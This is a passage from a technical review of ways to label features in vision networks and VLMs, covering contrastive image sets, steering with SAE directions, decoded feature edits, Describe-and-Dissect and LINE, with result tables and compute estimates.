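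The labels also predicted the features' activations better. The correlation score, based on SigLIP's predictions, rose significantly for all but one explainer. The largest gain, over 18%, was for the 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.

### Contrast when choosing from a list

Bouanani and colleagues also use the partners to improve methods that match features to a word list with CLIP. Contrastive Semantic Projection (CSP) subtracts from each top image's vector what it shares with its partner:

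$$v_k=\phi(x_k^+)-\gamma\,\big(\phi(x_k^+)\cdot\phi(x_k^-)\big)\,\phi(x_k^-)$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much to subtract. The method sums the resulting vectors, giving more weight to images with higher activations, and picks the text whose CLIP vector best matches the sum. Without the subtraction, the method is similar to SemanticLens, an earlier method that averages the vectors of the top images.

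For example, suppose CLIP's vectors had only two numbers, one for snouts and one for lawns. A top image has the vector (0.6, 0.8), and its partner, a lawn without a snout, has (0, 1). Before the subtraction, "lawn" scores 0.8 and "dog snout" scores 0.6. The dot product of the two vectors is 0.8, so with $\gamma=1$ the method subtracts 0.8 × (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0). "Dog snout" now scores 0.6 and "lawn" scores 0. With $\gamma=0.5$ the result is (0.6, 0.4), so "dog snout" still scores higher.

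The main test used 30 top images and 30 partners for each of 200 features in four subject models. The candidate labels were the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet. The researchers then added labels written by the 14-billion-parameter InternVL3, either from the top images alone or from the top images and their partners. The table gives the mean activation on generated pictures of the label, as a percentage of the feature's highest activation in the probing set.

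| Subject and method | Class names only | Plus VLM labels | Plus contrastive VLM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect | 31.1 | 36.4 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-50, SemanticLens | 28.2 | 32.4 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-50, Linear Explanations | 31.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| ResNet-50, CSP | 34.4 | 39.1 | 41.2 |
| TopK SAE, CLIP-Dissect | 53.2 | 55.8 | 57.8 |
| TopK SAE, SemanticLens | 50.4 | 53.1 | 53.6 |
| TopK SAE, Linear Explanations | 53.7 | 56.3 | 56.8 |
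| TopK SAE, CSP | 57.2 | 59.9 | 62.0 |

Averaged over all methods and subject models, adding ordinary VLM labels raised this score by 8.0%, and adding contrastive ones raised it by 10.3%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adding VLM labels of either kind. However, CSP kept a class name for more than half of the ResNet-50 features when contrastive labels were available.

Contrast tends to make labels more specific, and the activation on generated pictures doesn't penalise labels that are too narrow. The correlation score helps check for this. For CSP, it rose from 24.2% with class names to 25.3% with ordinary VLM labels and 25.7% with contrastive ones. The labels therefore don't seem to have become too narrow, but contrast added very little by this measure.

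Contrasting images help when two things usually appear together. For example, one SAE feature responds to spider webs, but almost all its top images also show a spider. The other methods labelled it "spider" or something similar. CSP's contrasting images included spiders and insects without webs, and its label was "spider web".

Subtracting the contrasting images can also remove too much. For a feature that responds to elephants, those images showed other animals in the same surroundings, so the subtraction weakened everything to do with animals, and CSP chose the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. With $\gamma=0.5$, it chose "African elephant".

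### The skin-lesion test

Features are harder to label with medical images because the images all look alike. Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 SAE features of a CLIP model trained for skin images, using about 25,000 photographs of skin lesions. The initial word list had only eight diagnoses. The InternVL models tended to write generic, non-medical labels, so GPT-5.2 wrote the additional labels from 16 top images and, in the contrastive version, 16 partner images. The table gives correlation scores in per cent, based on predictions by a skin-specific model.

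| Method | Eight diagnoses | Plus GPT-5.2 labels | Plus contrastive GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 21.5 | 22.8 | 22.9 |
| SemanticLens | 18.3 | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| Linear Explanations | 14.0 | 12.9 | 18.5 |
| CSP, $\gamma=1$ | 12.2 | 18.1 | 21.6 |
| CSP, $\gamma=0.5$ | 16.7 | 21.6 | 25.3 |

On average, contrastive labels raised the scores by 35%, compared with 13% for ordinary ones. But CSP, which started from a low score, accounts for much of the average, and CLIP-Dissect gained almost nothing from contrast. The standard errors are two to three points, so CSP's lead over CLIP-Dissect in the last column could be due to chance.

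Full subtraction ($\gamma=1$) did badly because the top images and their partners were so similar, with an average cosine of 0.96. For a pair with cosine $c$, it leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, which is 0.28 for $c=0.96$. Much of what remains may be incidental differences between two photographs. With $\gamma=0.5$, the remaining length is 0.56. The best $\gamma$ was close to 1 for everyday photographs and about 0.5 here, and Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way to choose it in advance.

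Some of the new labels were more useful to a doctor. Several methods labelled one feature "trichoscopic close-up", a type of photograph. The contrasting images were of the same type, and CSP chose "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

### Contrast or a larger explainer

The InternVL test could show whether contrast or a larger model helps more, but the paper plots the correlations for each model size without giving the exact values. A 38-billion-parameter model gained the most, which suggests that size and contrast work well together, perhaps because larger models are better at comparing two sets of images.

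Of the two, contrast takes less compute. If a grid of nine images takes 1,000 tokens and the instructions and answer take 200, the rule of thumb gives these totals per feature, in trillions of operations.

| Explainer size | Top images only | With contrasting images |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 19 | 35 |
| 14 billion | 34 | 62 |
| 38 billion | 91 | 167 |

The second grid nearly doubles the compute, while moving from a 14-billion-parameter model to a 38-billion-parameter one multiplies it by 2.7. Finding the partners adds almost no compute, because once CLIP has encoded 50,000 probing images, comparing nine top images with all of them takes about 900 million operations. A grid also takes much less compute than nine separate pictures, but each image gets fewer pixels, and VLMs name small parts less accurately at low resolution.

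Meissen and colleagues also gained far more from extra examples than from a larger explainer. Their examples included images that don't activate the feature, which provide contrast. For everyday photographs, it seems sensible to add contrasting images before paying for a larger model. For specialist images, the skin-lesion test suggests it is better to check first that the explainer can interpret them.

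### What the top images leave out

Top images show what tends to be present when a feature is highly active, which may not be what activates it. Comparing them with images that activate the feature less can rule out some of these coincidences, but only if the probing set includes images where the objects appear separately. If every web in the set has a spider and every spider has a web, the comparison can't show which one the feature responds to. The explainer can also be biased. Ferrando and colleagues measured a tendency for explainers to name the animal in a picture when the feature responds to the background.

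One way to test a label is to intervene on the feature and see what changes. Naghashyar and colleagues removed the direction of a feature associated with "above" from the model's activations while it answered questions. Accuracy fell by 15.5 points on questions about that relation and by 0.1 points on general questions. Removing random features from the same layer lowered accuracy on the spatial questions by only 0.9 points. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature for what the label describes. But interventions don't always have a visible effect. When Zhang and colleagues forced 100 object features to high values and asked the model what it saw in a blank white image, only 11 changed the answer.

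The top images also don't show what activates a feature more weakly, a problem that led Oikarinen and Weng to develop Linear Explanations. A natural remedy is to show images from all activation levels to the explainer. The activations are already in the table, so this need not cost more than using the top images.

Xu and colleagues tried a simple version, with five random samples in place of five top ones. The table gives the mean correlation scores.

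| Neurons that respond to | LLaVA, top | LLaVA, random | InternVL, top | InternVL, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.132 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.194 | 0.104 |
| Both | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.185 | 0.154 |

Top samples gave better labels in every case, though the difference was surprisingly small for visual neurons. Some of the score for visual neurons may come from generic labels such as "people", which would match the active patches in many photographs. The comparison also favours top samples because the test images all came from the neuron's top 20, so a label would get no credit for correctly describing weaker responses.

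Random samples would work even less well for SAE features because these features rarely fire. A researcher would instead have to pick some images from each activation level.

Using more images from further down the ranking also has drawbacks. When Bouanani and colleagues went from 30 to 100 top images on ResNet-50, activation on generated pictures fell by 14% for SemanticLens, which weights all the images equally, and by 4% for CSP, which gives weaker ones less weight. This measure also favours labels that describe strong responses. Linear Explanations, which fits its labels to the whole range of activations, had a mean correlation of 27.6% with class names alone, compared with 24.2% for CSP, even though CSP's labels activated the features more. A fair test for VLMs would give the explainer images from every activation level and score its labels on held-out images chosen the same way, which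 none of these four studies did.

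## Steering a VLM with the feature itself

A feature's top images always contain other things, and the explainer may name one of those instead. Ferrando and colleagues avoid this problem by using no photographs. Their method, called steering, works on features inside a VLM's vision encoder. They give the VLM a blank image and switch the feature on artificially while the encoder processes the image. Then they ask the language model to describe the picture and use its answer as the label.

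### How steering works

Let $z_p$ be the list of numbers that the encoder holds for patch $p$ of the blank image, at the layer the SAE covers. Steering adds the direction of feature $i$ to every one of these lists:

$$z_p' = z_p+\alpha\,W_{\mathrm{dec}}[i,:]\qquad\text{for every patch } p$$

Here $W_{\mathrm{dec}}[i,:]$ is that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The encoder's later layers process the changed lists as usual, and the language model receives the result. The VLM's weights stay the same, so only the SAE needs training.

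For feature 3,107, the added vector represents a dog snout. Adding it at every patch should make the encoder's output similar to its output for a picture full of snouts, and the language model might answer "a close-up of a dog's muzzle". If $\alpha$ is too small, the language model will describe a blank image. If it is too large, the later layers receive activations unlike any in training, and their output may be meaningless.

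Adding the vector to every patch probably also helps it reach the language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that Gemma 3 averages the encoder's 64-by-64 grid of patches down to 16 by 16 before passing it on. This averaging preserves a change made to every patch, but would dilute a change to a single patch because its 15 neighbours would be unchanged.

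According to the prompt, the image highlights an element, which could be anything from a simple visual pattern to an abstract concept. The VLM must describe it in one clear sentence with fixed opening words, preferably giving a general interpretation. The prompt includes no option to answer that nothing is there.

Ferrando and colleagues also combine steering with top-k images. In this hybrid, they give the VLM the feature's top images, marked with masks or heatmaps, and add the feature's vector inside the encoder as it processes them. If the images for feature 3,107 show dogs on lawns, the added vector strengthens the encoder's representation of the snouts relative to the grass.

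### Scores for the three methods

The table gives mean scores for Gemma 3. AUC and mean activation are computed on images generated from the label. IoU and CLIP similarity measure how well the label matches real photographs that activate the feature. Steering involves no photographs to mark, so its scores are the same in the mask and heatmap rows.

| Layer and score | Marking | Steering | Top-k images | Hybrid |
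|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle, AUC | heatmaps | 0.675 | 0.791 | 0.838 |
| Later, AUC | heatmaps | 0.773 | 0.857 | 0.908 |
| Later, AUC | masks | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.810 |
| Later, mean activation | heatmaps | 1.473 | 1.609 | 2.156 |
| Later, mean activation | masks | 1.473 | 1.453 | 1.691 |
| Later, IoU | heatmaps | 0.204 | 0.186 | 0.183 |
| Later, IoU | masks | 0.204 | 0.194 | 0.196 |
| Later, CLIP similarity | heatmaps | 0.182 | 0.187 | 0.186 |
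| Later, CLIP similarity | masks | 0.182 | 0.188 | 0.190 |

On the middle layer, steering alone is well above chance (an AUC of 0.5) but clearly worse than top-k images. The hybrid has the highest AUC and mean activation in every row. Ferrando and colleagues report the same advantage for the hybrid on a middle layer of InternVL3-14B, a VLM from another developer, so the advantage isn't specific to Gemma 3.

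The paper claims that the hybrid is best on all four scores, but this isn't true for the later layer of Gemma 3. Steering has the highest IoU there, and with heatmaps the hybrid scores slightly below plain top-k images on both IoU and CLIP similarity. The hybrid is clearly better only on the scores that use generated pictures. Those scores barely penalise a label that is too narrow, so some of the gain could come from labels that describe only the feature's strongest responses. A correlation score on ordinary photographs would help to test this.

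On the later layer, switching from masks to heatmaps raised the AUC of top-k labels by 0.075, more than adding steering did (0.028 with masks and 0.051 with heatmaps). Heatmaps leave the surroundings visible, which may make the marked part easier to recognise.

The methods do well on different features, which average scores don't show. For each feature in the middle layer, Ferrando and colleagues ranked the three labels on every score and kept the one with the best total rank. They kept the hybrid label most often, but they kept the steering label about as often as the top-k images label, even though steering scored lower on average. Steering was particularly good at labelling low-level patterns such as textures.

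Ferrando and colleagues then searched the steering labels for concepts that earlier research had found only in DINOv2, a vision model trained without text. They found one feature labelled as a blurred background that gives a sense of depth, and another labelled as converging lines that create perspective. They call these findings anecdotal, but a plain list of object names would probably not have included either concept.

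### Are the labels really about the feature?

A language model asked to describe a blank image might make something up. To check for this, Ferrando and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 features from Gemma 3's middle layer, replacing the real feature directions with false ones. One control used random vectors of the same length as the real ones, and the other used randomly permuted feature directions. The top-k images in this test had masks.

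| Vector or method | AUC | Mean activation | IoU | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, true direction | 0.691 | 0.353 | 0.204 | 0.186 |
| Steering, random vector | 0.439 | 0.008 | 0.149 | 0.179 |
| Steering, permuted directions | 0.448 | 0.008 | 0.138 | 0.161 |
| Top-k images | 0.740 | 0.365 | 0.206 | 0.190 |
| Hybrid | 0.806 | 0.518 | 0.209 | 0.193 |

With false directions, pictures of the label hardly activated the feature, and AUC was as low as *CoSy* reported for random class names. The true direction therefore gives the language model information about the feature.

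The controls also show that the other two scores are poor at distinguishing good labels from bad ones. Labels produced with a random vector score 96% as high on CLIP similarity as labels produced with the true direction, and 73% as high on IoU. Differences of a few thousandths on these scores, such as those between top-k images and the hybrid, are therefore weak evidence that one method's labels are better.

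Larger language models wrote better labels. IoU and CLIP similarity rose consistently as Ferrando and colleagues moved from the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to the versions with 12 and 27 billion. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), all three share one vision encoder, which stayed frozen during training, so the features and their directions are identical and only the model that describes them changes. However, the paper plots IoU on a scale from 0.17 to 0.22, so the gain is at most about 0.05. This still doesn't seem trivial, because the random vectors scored only 0.055 below the true directions.

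### Backgrounds that get labelled as animals

The top images for a feature that responds to water may mostly show ducks, so an explainer will tend to label the feature "duck". Ferrando and colleagues call this contextual bias. To measure it, they selected features to which steering had given background labels with a high IoU. They had Gemma 3 27B sort the other methods' labels for these features into backgrounds, animals and everything else.

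The paper reports that 47.7% of the top-k labels made with heatmaps named an animal, but it gives the count as 125 out of 300, which is 41.7%. A count of 143 would match the printed percentage, so either number could be the misprint. The share for the hybrid was 38.6%, so adding steering reduced animal labels by about nine percentage points if the printed percentage is right, or about three if the count is right. With 300 features, a difference of three points could easily be due to chance.

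The rate is high whichever number is correct, but it isn't quite an error rate, because Ferrando and colleagues chose features that steering had labelled as backgrounds. Steering therefore can't be wrong about any of them in this test. The high IoU makes those labels plausible, since it shows that the active patches overlap the background. But a feature for ducks on water that is active on both the duck and the water could also meet these conditions, and "duck" would then be partly right. A fairer test would use features whose meaning is known independently, for instance from images that show the same animal on different backgrounds.

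### Agreement between two methods as a filter

Steering labels and top-k labels are based on different evidence, so they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Ferrando and colleagues used a text-embedding model to measure the similarity in meaning between each feature's two labels. Top-k labels that were more similar to the steering label scored higher on IoU and CLIP similarity, for both Gemma 3 and InternVL3.

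A researcher who already has top-k labels can use steering to find doubtful ones. This takes one more VLM call per feature, with a blank image, and a comparison of two short texts, but no generated pictures. If top-k images give "duck" and steering gives "rippling water", the researcher can pass the feature to a slower method or to a person.

When the steering and top-k labels for a feature disagree, either could be wrong. Steering scores lower on average, so its label will often be the wrong one, and discarding every feature on which the methods disagree would lose many good top-k labels. Agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right either, because the same language model writes both and may give the same vague answer twice if it lacks the right word for a feature.

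### What steering costs

Steering needs only one blank image, so by the usual rule of thumb, Ferrando and colleagues put its cost per feature at

$$2P\,(T_{\mathrm{prompt}}+T_{\mathrm{img}}+T_{\mathrm{label}})$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in the whole VLM. Top-k images and the hybrid replace $T_{\mathrm{img}}$ with $k\,T_{\mathrm{img}}$. They also need a one-time pass over the $N$ images of the probing set to find the top images, which the paper puts at

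$$2N\,T_{\mathrm{img}}\,(P+P_{\mathrm{SAE}})$$

Here $P_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ is the number of weights in the SAE's encoder, about 9 million for 8,192 features. According to the paper, the one-time pass accounts for most of the total when $N$ is large.

For Gemma 3 27B, the paper sets $T_{\mathrm{img}}$ at 4,096. If the prompt and label total 200 tokens, steering needs 232 trillion operations per feature, while labelling from five top images needs 1,117 trillion, or 4.8 times as many. A one-time pass over 50,000 photographs would take 11 million trillion operations. By these formulas, for fewer than about 9,900 features, the pass takes more operations than labelling them all from top images.

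Two of the paper's assumptions make these figures too high. The features are in the vision encoder, so recording their activations requires running only the encoder, not the 27-billion-parameter language model. The encoder has about 400 million parameters, so the one-time pass takes about 66 times less compute. An SAE on a middle layer reduces the compute further, because the encoder can stop there.

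The other assumption is that the language model receives 4,096 tokens per image. The Gemma 3 report gives the number as 256, because of the averaging described earlier. A more accurate formula counts the two parts separately:

$$k\,(2P_{\mathrm{enc}}\times 4096+2P_{\mathrm{LM}}\times 256)+2P_{\mathrm{LM}}\,(T_{\mathrm{prompt}}+T_{\mathrm{label}})$$

For each image, the encoder takes 3.3 trillion operations and the language model takes 13.8 trillion. Processing the text takes another 10.8 trillion, regardless of the number of images. The table compares the two calculations, in trillions of operations.

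| Task | Paper's formulas | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| One pass over 50,000 photographs | 11,063,000 | 168,000 |
| Steering, one feature | 232 | 28 |
| Five top images, one feature | 1,117 | 96 |
| Steering, 7,690 live features | 1,784,000 | 215,000 |
| Five top images, 7,690 live features | 8,588,000 | 741,000 |

After the correction, the one-time pass makes up 18% of the total for top-k labels, compared with 56% under the paper's formulas. Above about 1,700 features, labelling makes up more of the total than the pass does. So for a whole SAE, the cost per feature matters most, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

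Steering still takes less computation than top-k labelling, but the difference is smaller than the paper's formulas suggest. Per feature, top-k labelling takes 3.5 times as many operations as steering, down from 4.8 times, because the text now accounts for a larger share of the operations. For all 7,690 features, including the one-time pass, it takes 4.2 times as many, compared with 11 times under the paper's formulas. The difference in run time may be smaller still, because both methods write labels of about the same length, and writing a label one token at a time uses a GPU less efficiently than reading images does.

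Avoiding the probing set also saves little work for anyone who trains the SAE first. Ferrando and colleagues trained theirs on 1.28 million photographs, about 26 times as many as in this example, and had to run each one through the encoder. Avoiding the set is more useful to someone who downloads a trained SAE and has no suitable photographs.

The probing set can also be smaller. Top-k labels improved with more photographs, but the gains shrank noticeably after about 15,000. The hybrid's labels were much better than top-k labels even with small probing sets. With 15,000 photographs, the one-time pass would take about 50,000 trillion operations, or 6% of the total.

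The size of the language model has a larger effect on the computing resources that steering needs. By the same calculation, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 7 trillion operations per feature, a quarter of what the 27-billion-parameter version needs. It also takes 8 GB of memory at full precision, compared with 54 GB.

In newer models, the relative amount of computation needed for steering depends on the maximum number of tokens per image. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists five options for this maximum, from 70 to 1,120. If we again allow 200 tokens of text and count only the language model's computation, five images take twice as much computation as one at the lowest setting and 4.4 times as much at the highest.

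### Where steering doesn't work

Steering only works if a language model can interpret the encoder's output. This rules out most of the networks in earlier sections, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, unless someone first trains a connection between that network and a language model. It also rules out some VLMs. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) notes that the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. Its language model processes patches of pixels directly, so a researcher would have to train the SAE on the language model's layers and steer there.

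Research on language models suggests that training can loosen this restriction. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also add an SAE feature's direction to a model's activations, but they train the model's later layers to describe it. The trained model could explain features that were not in its training data and, with a small adapter, features from other language models. When they added several directions at once, the model's explanation combined their meanings. A similar adapter might let a VLM describe features from an unrelated vision network, but training it would require example features with known labels. Ferrando and colleagues call this kind of training a promising approach for vision.

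Invented labels are a more immediate problem. When Ferrando and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the steering prompt and a blank image without adding any feature, the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions correctly described an empty white space, but the 27-billion-parameter version described a stylised bird in flight. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the unnatural input may be the cause. The prompt's claim that the image highlights something may also contribute.

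The model that writes the best labels on average is therefore also the one that describes a picture even when there is none. If a feature's vector has little effect on the encoder's output, the 27-billion-parameter model might label the feature as a bird, and the label wouldn't reveal the error. The random-vector test shows that most labels don't arise this way, but it can't rule this out for any particular label. A simple precaution would be to record the VLM's answer without steering and distrust any label that closely resembles it. Allowing the VLM to answer "nothing" might also help.

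### Decoding the steered feature into a picture

Steering can also work without a language model. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, change a feature's activation and then turn the encoder's output back into an image, so that the effect of the feature becomes visible. They start from a real photograph and change only the patches where the feature is most active:

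$$h_p'=h_p+(\gamma-1)\,z_{p,k}\,w_k$$

Here $h_p$ is the encoder's list of numbers for patch $p$, $z_{p,k}$ is the activation of feature $k$ on that patch, and $w_k$ is the feature's direction. Setting $\gamma=0$ removes the feature, $\gamma=1$ leaves it unchanged, and $\gamma=4$ makes it four times as strong. A decoder trained separately to rebuild images from this encoder's output then converts the result into an image.

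One feature's top images showed birds with pale tail feathers. The feature could have represented the tail's colour, the tail's position or flight. When Gu and colleagues increased the feature, the tail turned white and the rest of the bird stayed much the same, so colour was the best explanation.

To test whether such pictures help in general, they gave GPT-5.6 Terra, a VLM from OpenAI, different kinds of evidence about a feature. The VLM then had to pick which of two new photographs activated the feature more, where the two looked alike overall but differed strongly in activation. The test covered two vision encoders, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and four image collections, with 1,000 features and 5,000 pairs for each of the eight combinations. Random guessing would score 50%. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three collections with DINOv3, and the average over all eight combinations.

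| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text label written from top images | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 | 63.6 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| Top images and edited pictures | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 | 67.5 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| All three kinds | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 72.7 |

Adding images with low activations raised accuracy by 5.0 points on average, and adding edited pictures on top of those raised it by only 1.0 more. Low-activation images are also much easier to obtain, because edited pictures require a trained decoder and two or more drawings for every top image. Edited pictures still helped in seven of the eight combinations, most consistently on birds and cars, where features tend to differ in small details.

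The benefit is less clear for written labels. In a smaller test with 200 bird features, GPT-5.6 Terra summarised the evidence in one sentence and then used only that sentence. Gu and colleagues also calculated CLIP similarity and IoU for labels written from each kind of evidence.

| Evidence for the label | Correct answers (%) | CLIP similarity | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 62.9 | 0.204 | 0.240 |
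| Top images and edited pictures | 64.7 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 67.3 | 0.202 | 0.248 |
| All three kinds | 67.1 | 0.202 | 0.232 |

Edited pictures added 1.8 points when the label came from top images alone and nothing when low-activation images were also available. The VLM got 72.9% right when it saw all the evidence, almost six points more than when the evidence was reduced to a one-sentence label. Gu and colleagues think one concise sentence can't convey everything the images show. CLIP similarity and IoU hardly reflected the differences between the labels, which is another reason to give these metrics little weight when comparing steering with top-k images.

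The edited pictures aren't fully reliable either. Gu and colleagues put them back through the encoder and found that the feature had changed in the intended direction in 64.4% of cases, which isn't far above chance. The figure was 87.0% for features of the encoder's summary token, a list of numbers that represents the whole image. The decoder can't use this token, so they changed those features indirectly, by steering a combination of the patch features that influence them. They attribute the failures to limitations of both the SAEs and the decoder.

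Steering requires a vision encoder with a language model attached. Gu and colleagues decode a picture instead, so they can examine DINOv3, which has no language model, but they need a decoder trained for each encoder. Gu and colleagues also excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so their results don't show how well steering works where Ferrando and colleagues found it most useful.

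## Proposing labels and testing them on generated images: Describe-and-Dissect and LINE

A text-to-image model can help choose a label as well as score a finished one. If "dog snout" and "grass" both seem plausible for feature 3,107, a researcher can keep the one whose generated pictures activate the feature more, even if grass never appears without a dog in the probing set. Unlike steering, this test works on any network whose activations a researcher can record.

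### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues built a method around this test, called Describe-and-Dissect, which they released in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025. The method first adds close-ups to the probing set. A program crops the most active areas of the neuron's top photographs and ranks the crops together with the whole photographs. Crops and whole photographs are both useful. For one neuron, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole photographs suggested water.

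BLIP, a small captioning model, then writes a caption for each of the top images, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo condenses the captions into five candidate labels of one to five words. The prompt specifies that a label should cover most of the captions, so one odd image doesn't spoil the label. But GPT-3.5 Turbo receives only text, so it misses anything the captions leave out, such as contrast or an object's position.

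Finally, Stable Diffusion draws ten pictures of each candidate. The method runs all 50 through the subject model and ranks them by activation, with 1 for the highest. If $r_{ji}$ is the $i$-th best rank among the pictures of candidate $j$, then

$$R_j=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}r_{ji}^2$$

is low for a candidate with several strongly activating pictures. If the best "dog snout" pictures rank 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, $R_j$ is 15. If the best "dog" pictures rank 4, 7, 8, 9 and 12, it is 71. The method sorts the candidates by $R_j$, lowest first, and scores each one as

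$$(5-\mathrm{place}_j)\times s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's pictures and the neuron's top images. The multiplier is 4 for first place and 3 for second, so the second candidate can win only if its pictures are over a third more similar to the top images.

A simpler formula would probably work as well. Volunteers gave labels chosen by the plain mean rank an average rating of 3.95 out of 5, compared with 3.91 for the squared ranks and 3.93 for the full formula.

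Testing the labels on generated images improved them only a little. On 200 neurons from ResNet-50, people rated the full method's labels 3.97 on average, compared with 3.84 for the first candidate from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ratings did not improve in the earliest of the four layers and rose by 0.11 to 0.24 in the others. With 400 ratings, the difference of 0.13 is probably real, but users who need to save computation would lose little by skipping this test.

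The whole method takes 38.8 seconds per neuron on a Tesla V100, nearly ten times as long as Linear Explanations takes on the same type of GPU. Bai and colleagues hadn't optimised it for speed, and they don't say how much of the time is spent generating images.

They also tried other language models on 26 output neurons. The labels' average similarity to the class names was 0.14 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.45 with GPT-4 Turbo, which cost 20 times as much, and 0.47 with LLaMA 2, which is free. But over all 1,000 output neurons, the GPT-3.5 Turbo version scored 0.46. Either those 26 neurons were unusually hard for it or something went wrong in that run, so the comparison is weak evidence for paying for a larger model.

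### How people rated the labels

Bai and colleagues first tried to score labels for 103 hidden neurons by comparing them with the sentences people wrote for MILAN's dataset. They chose neurons whose annotators roughly agreed. Giving every neuron the label "depictions" scored higher than every labelling method on all three measures of text similarity. They concluded that the sentences were too noisy to use and asked crowd workers to rate the labels directly.

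Each worker saw a neuron's top ten images and four labels, rated each label from 1 to 5 and picked the best. The study covered 800 hidden neurons in ResNet-50 and 200 in ResNet-18, with three workers per neuron.

| Method | ResNet-50, mean rating | ResNet-50, picked as best (%) | ResNet-18, mean rating | ResNet-18, picked as best (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9 | 4.14 | 54.7 |
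| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1 | 3.52 | 19.4 |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3 | 3.14 | 13.3 |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7 | 3.33 | 12.6 |

These results exclude the 27% of responses in which the worker's favourite label wasn't among those they had rated highest. The test also somewhat favours Describe-and-Dissect, because the workers saw images ranked by average activation, as in its own code, while MILAN was designed for images ranked by peak activation. And because the workers saw only the top-ranked images, they couldn't tell when a label was too broad. Bai and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such comparisons.

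They also tested the labels on ordinary images at every level of activation. For each category in CIFAR-100, they found the neuron whose label was closest to the category's name and measured how well its activation separated that category from the rest. The average AUC was 0.74 with Describe-and-Dissect's labels and 0.65 with MILAN's.

Describe-and-Dissect compares the five candidates only with one another, so every neuron gets a label, however weakly the winning pictures activate it. In a classifier of satellite images, it labelled 42% of the neurons in one layer "fishing". Deleting all of those neurons did not change the accuracy for any class, and Bai and colleagues conclude that they are irrelevant to the task. Perhaps they never fire. Every image would then tie at zero, and a sorting program could put the same arbitrary images first for each neuron. This might explain the label, because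 the probing set included ImageNet, whose first class is the tench, a fish that many of the photographs show in an angler's hands.

### LINE: a search guided by scores

Describe-and-Dissect cannot find a better label if all five candidates are poor. LINE, which Zaigrajew and colleagues released in April 2026, gives the test results back to a language model and asks for another label. LINE labels a neuron as follows.

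1. Run 50 photographs of each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the subject model and score each class by the neuron's activation.
2. Put the top five classes and five random ones on a scoreboard. Generate five pictures of each and replace its score with the neuron's mean activation on them.
3. Show the scoreboard to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, and ask for one new concept of one to three words. The prompt forbids it to repeat its own earlier proposals.
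4. Generate five pictures of the concept with Stable Diffusion XL, varying the camera angle and lighting. Add the concept to the scoreboard with the neuron's mean activation on the pictures.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the language model has made ten proposals.
6. Show it the three highest-scoring concepts, ask what they have in common and score the answer in the same way.
7. Return the concept with the highest score.

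The language model receives only a list of words with numbers, without any photographs or captions. If "strawberry" and "cherry" are near the top and "jewel" is further down, it might propose "red fruit". The random classes provide examples of what doesn't activate the neuron. The method scores 21 concepts on 105 pictures, about twice as many as Describe-and-Dissect uses.

Zaigrajew and colleagues trace the whole process for one neuron in a late layer of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise scenes. The scoreboard starts with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72, "barbell" at 0.62 and "parallel bars" at 0.35. The other six classes, from "leonberg" (a dog breed) to "chocolate sauce", score between 0.27 and 0.06. The language model then makes these proposals.

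| Step | Proposal | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

At step 2, the model proposes that "pool table" scores high because of its flat surface, but the generated images don't support this. At step 3, it links the exercise equipment and proposes "weightlifting", which isn't an ImageNet class and scores far above every other label. Three of the ten proposals only repeat classes from the starting list, which the rule against repetition doesn't seem to cover. Others, such as "weighted axis", are too abstract for the image generator to draw well.

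Zaigrajew and colleagues treat "pool table" as a wrong first guess, but pictures of pool tables activated the neuron more than pictures of dumbbells did. The neuron may be polysemantic, or it may respond to something that gyms and games rooms share. Either way, "weightlifting" covers only part of what activates it, and the summary's attempt to combine the two ideas scored lower than "pool table" alone. They acknowledge that the search tends to follow the highest-scoring idea and neglect a neuron's other meanings, and they recommend reading the whole scoreboard, where "pool table" is still second.

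### Two scores that rank the methods differently

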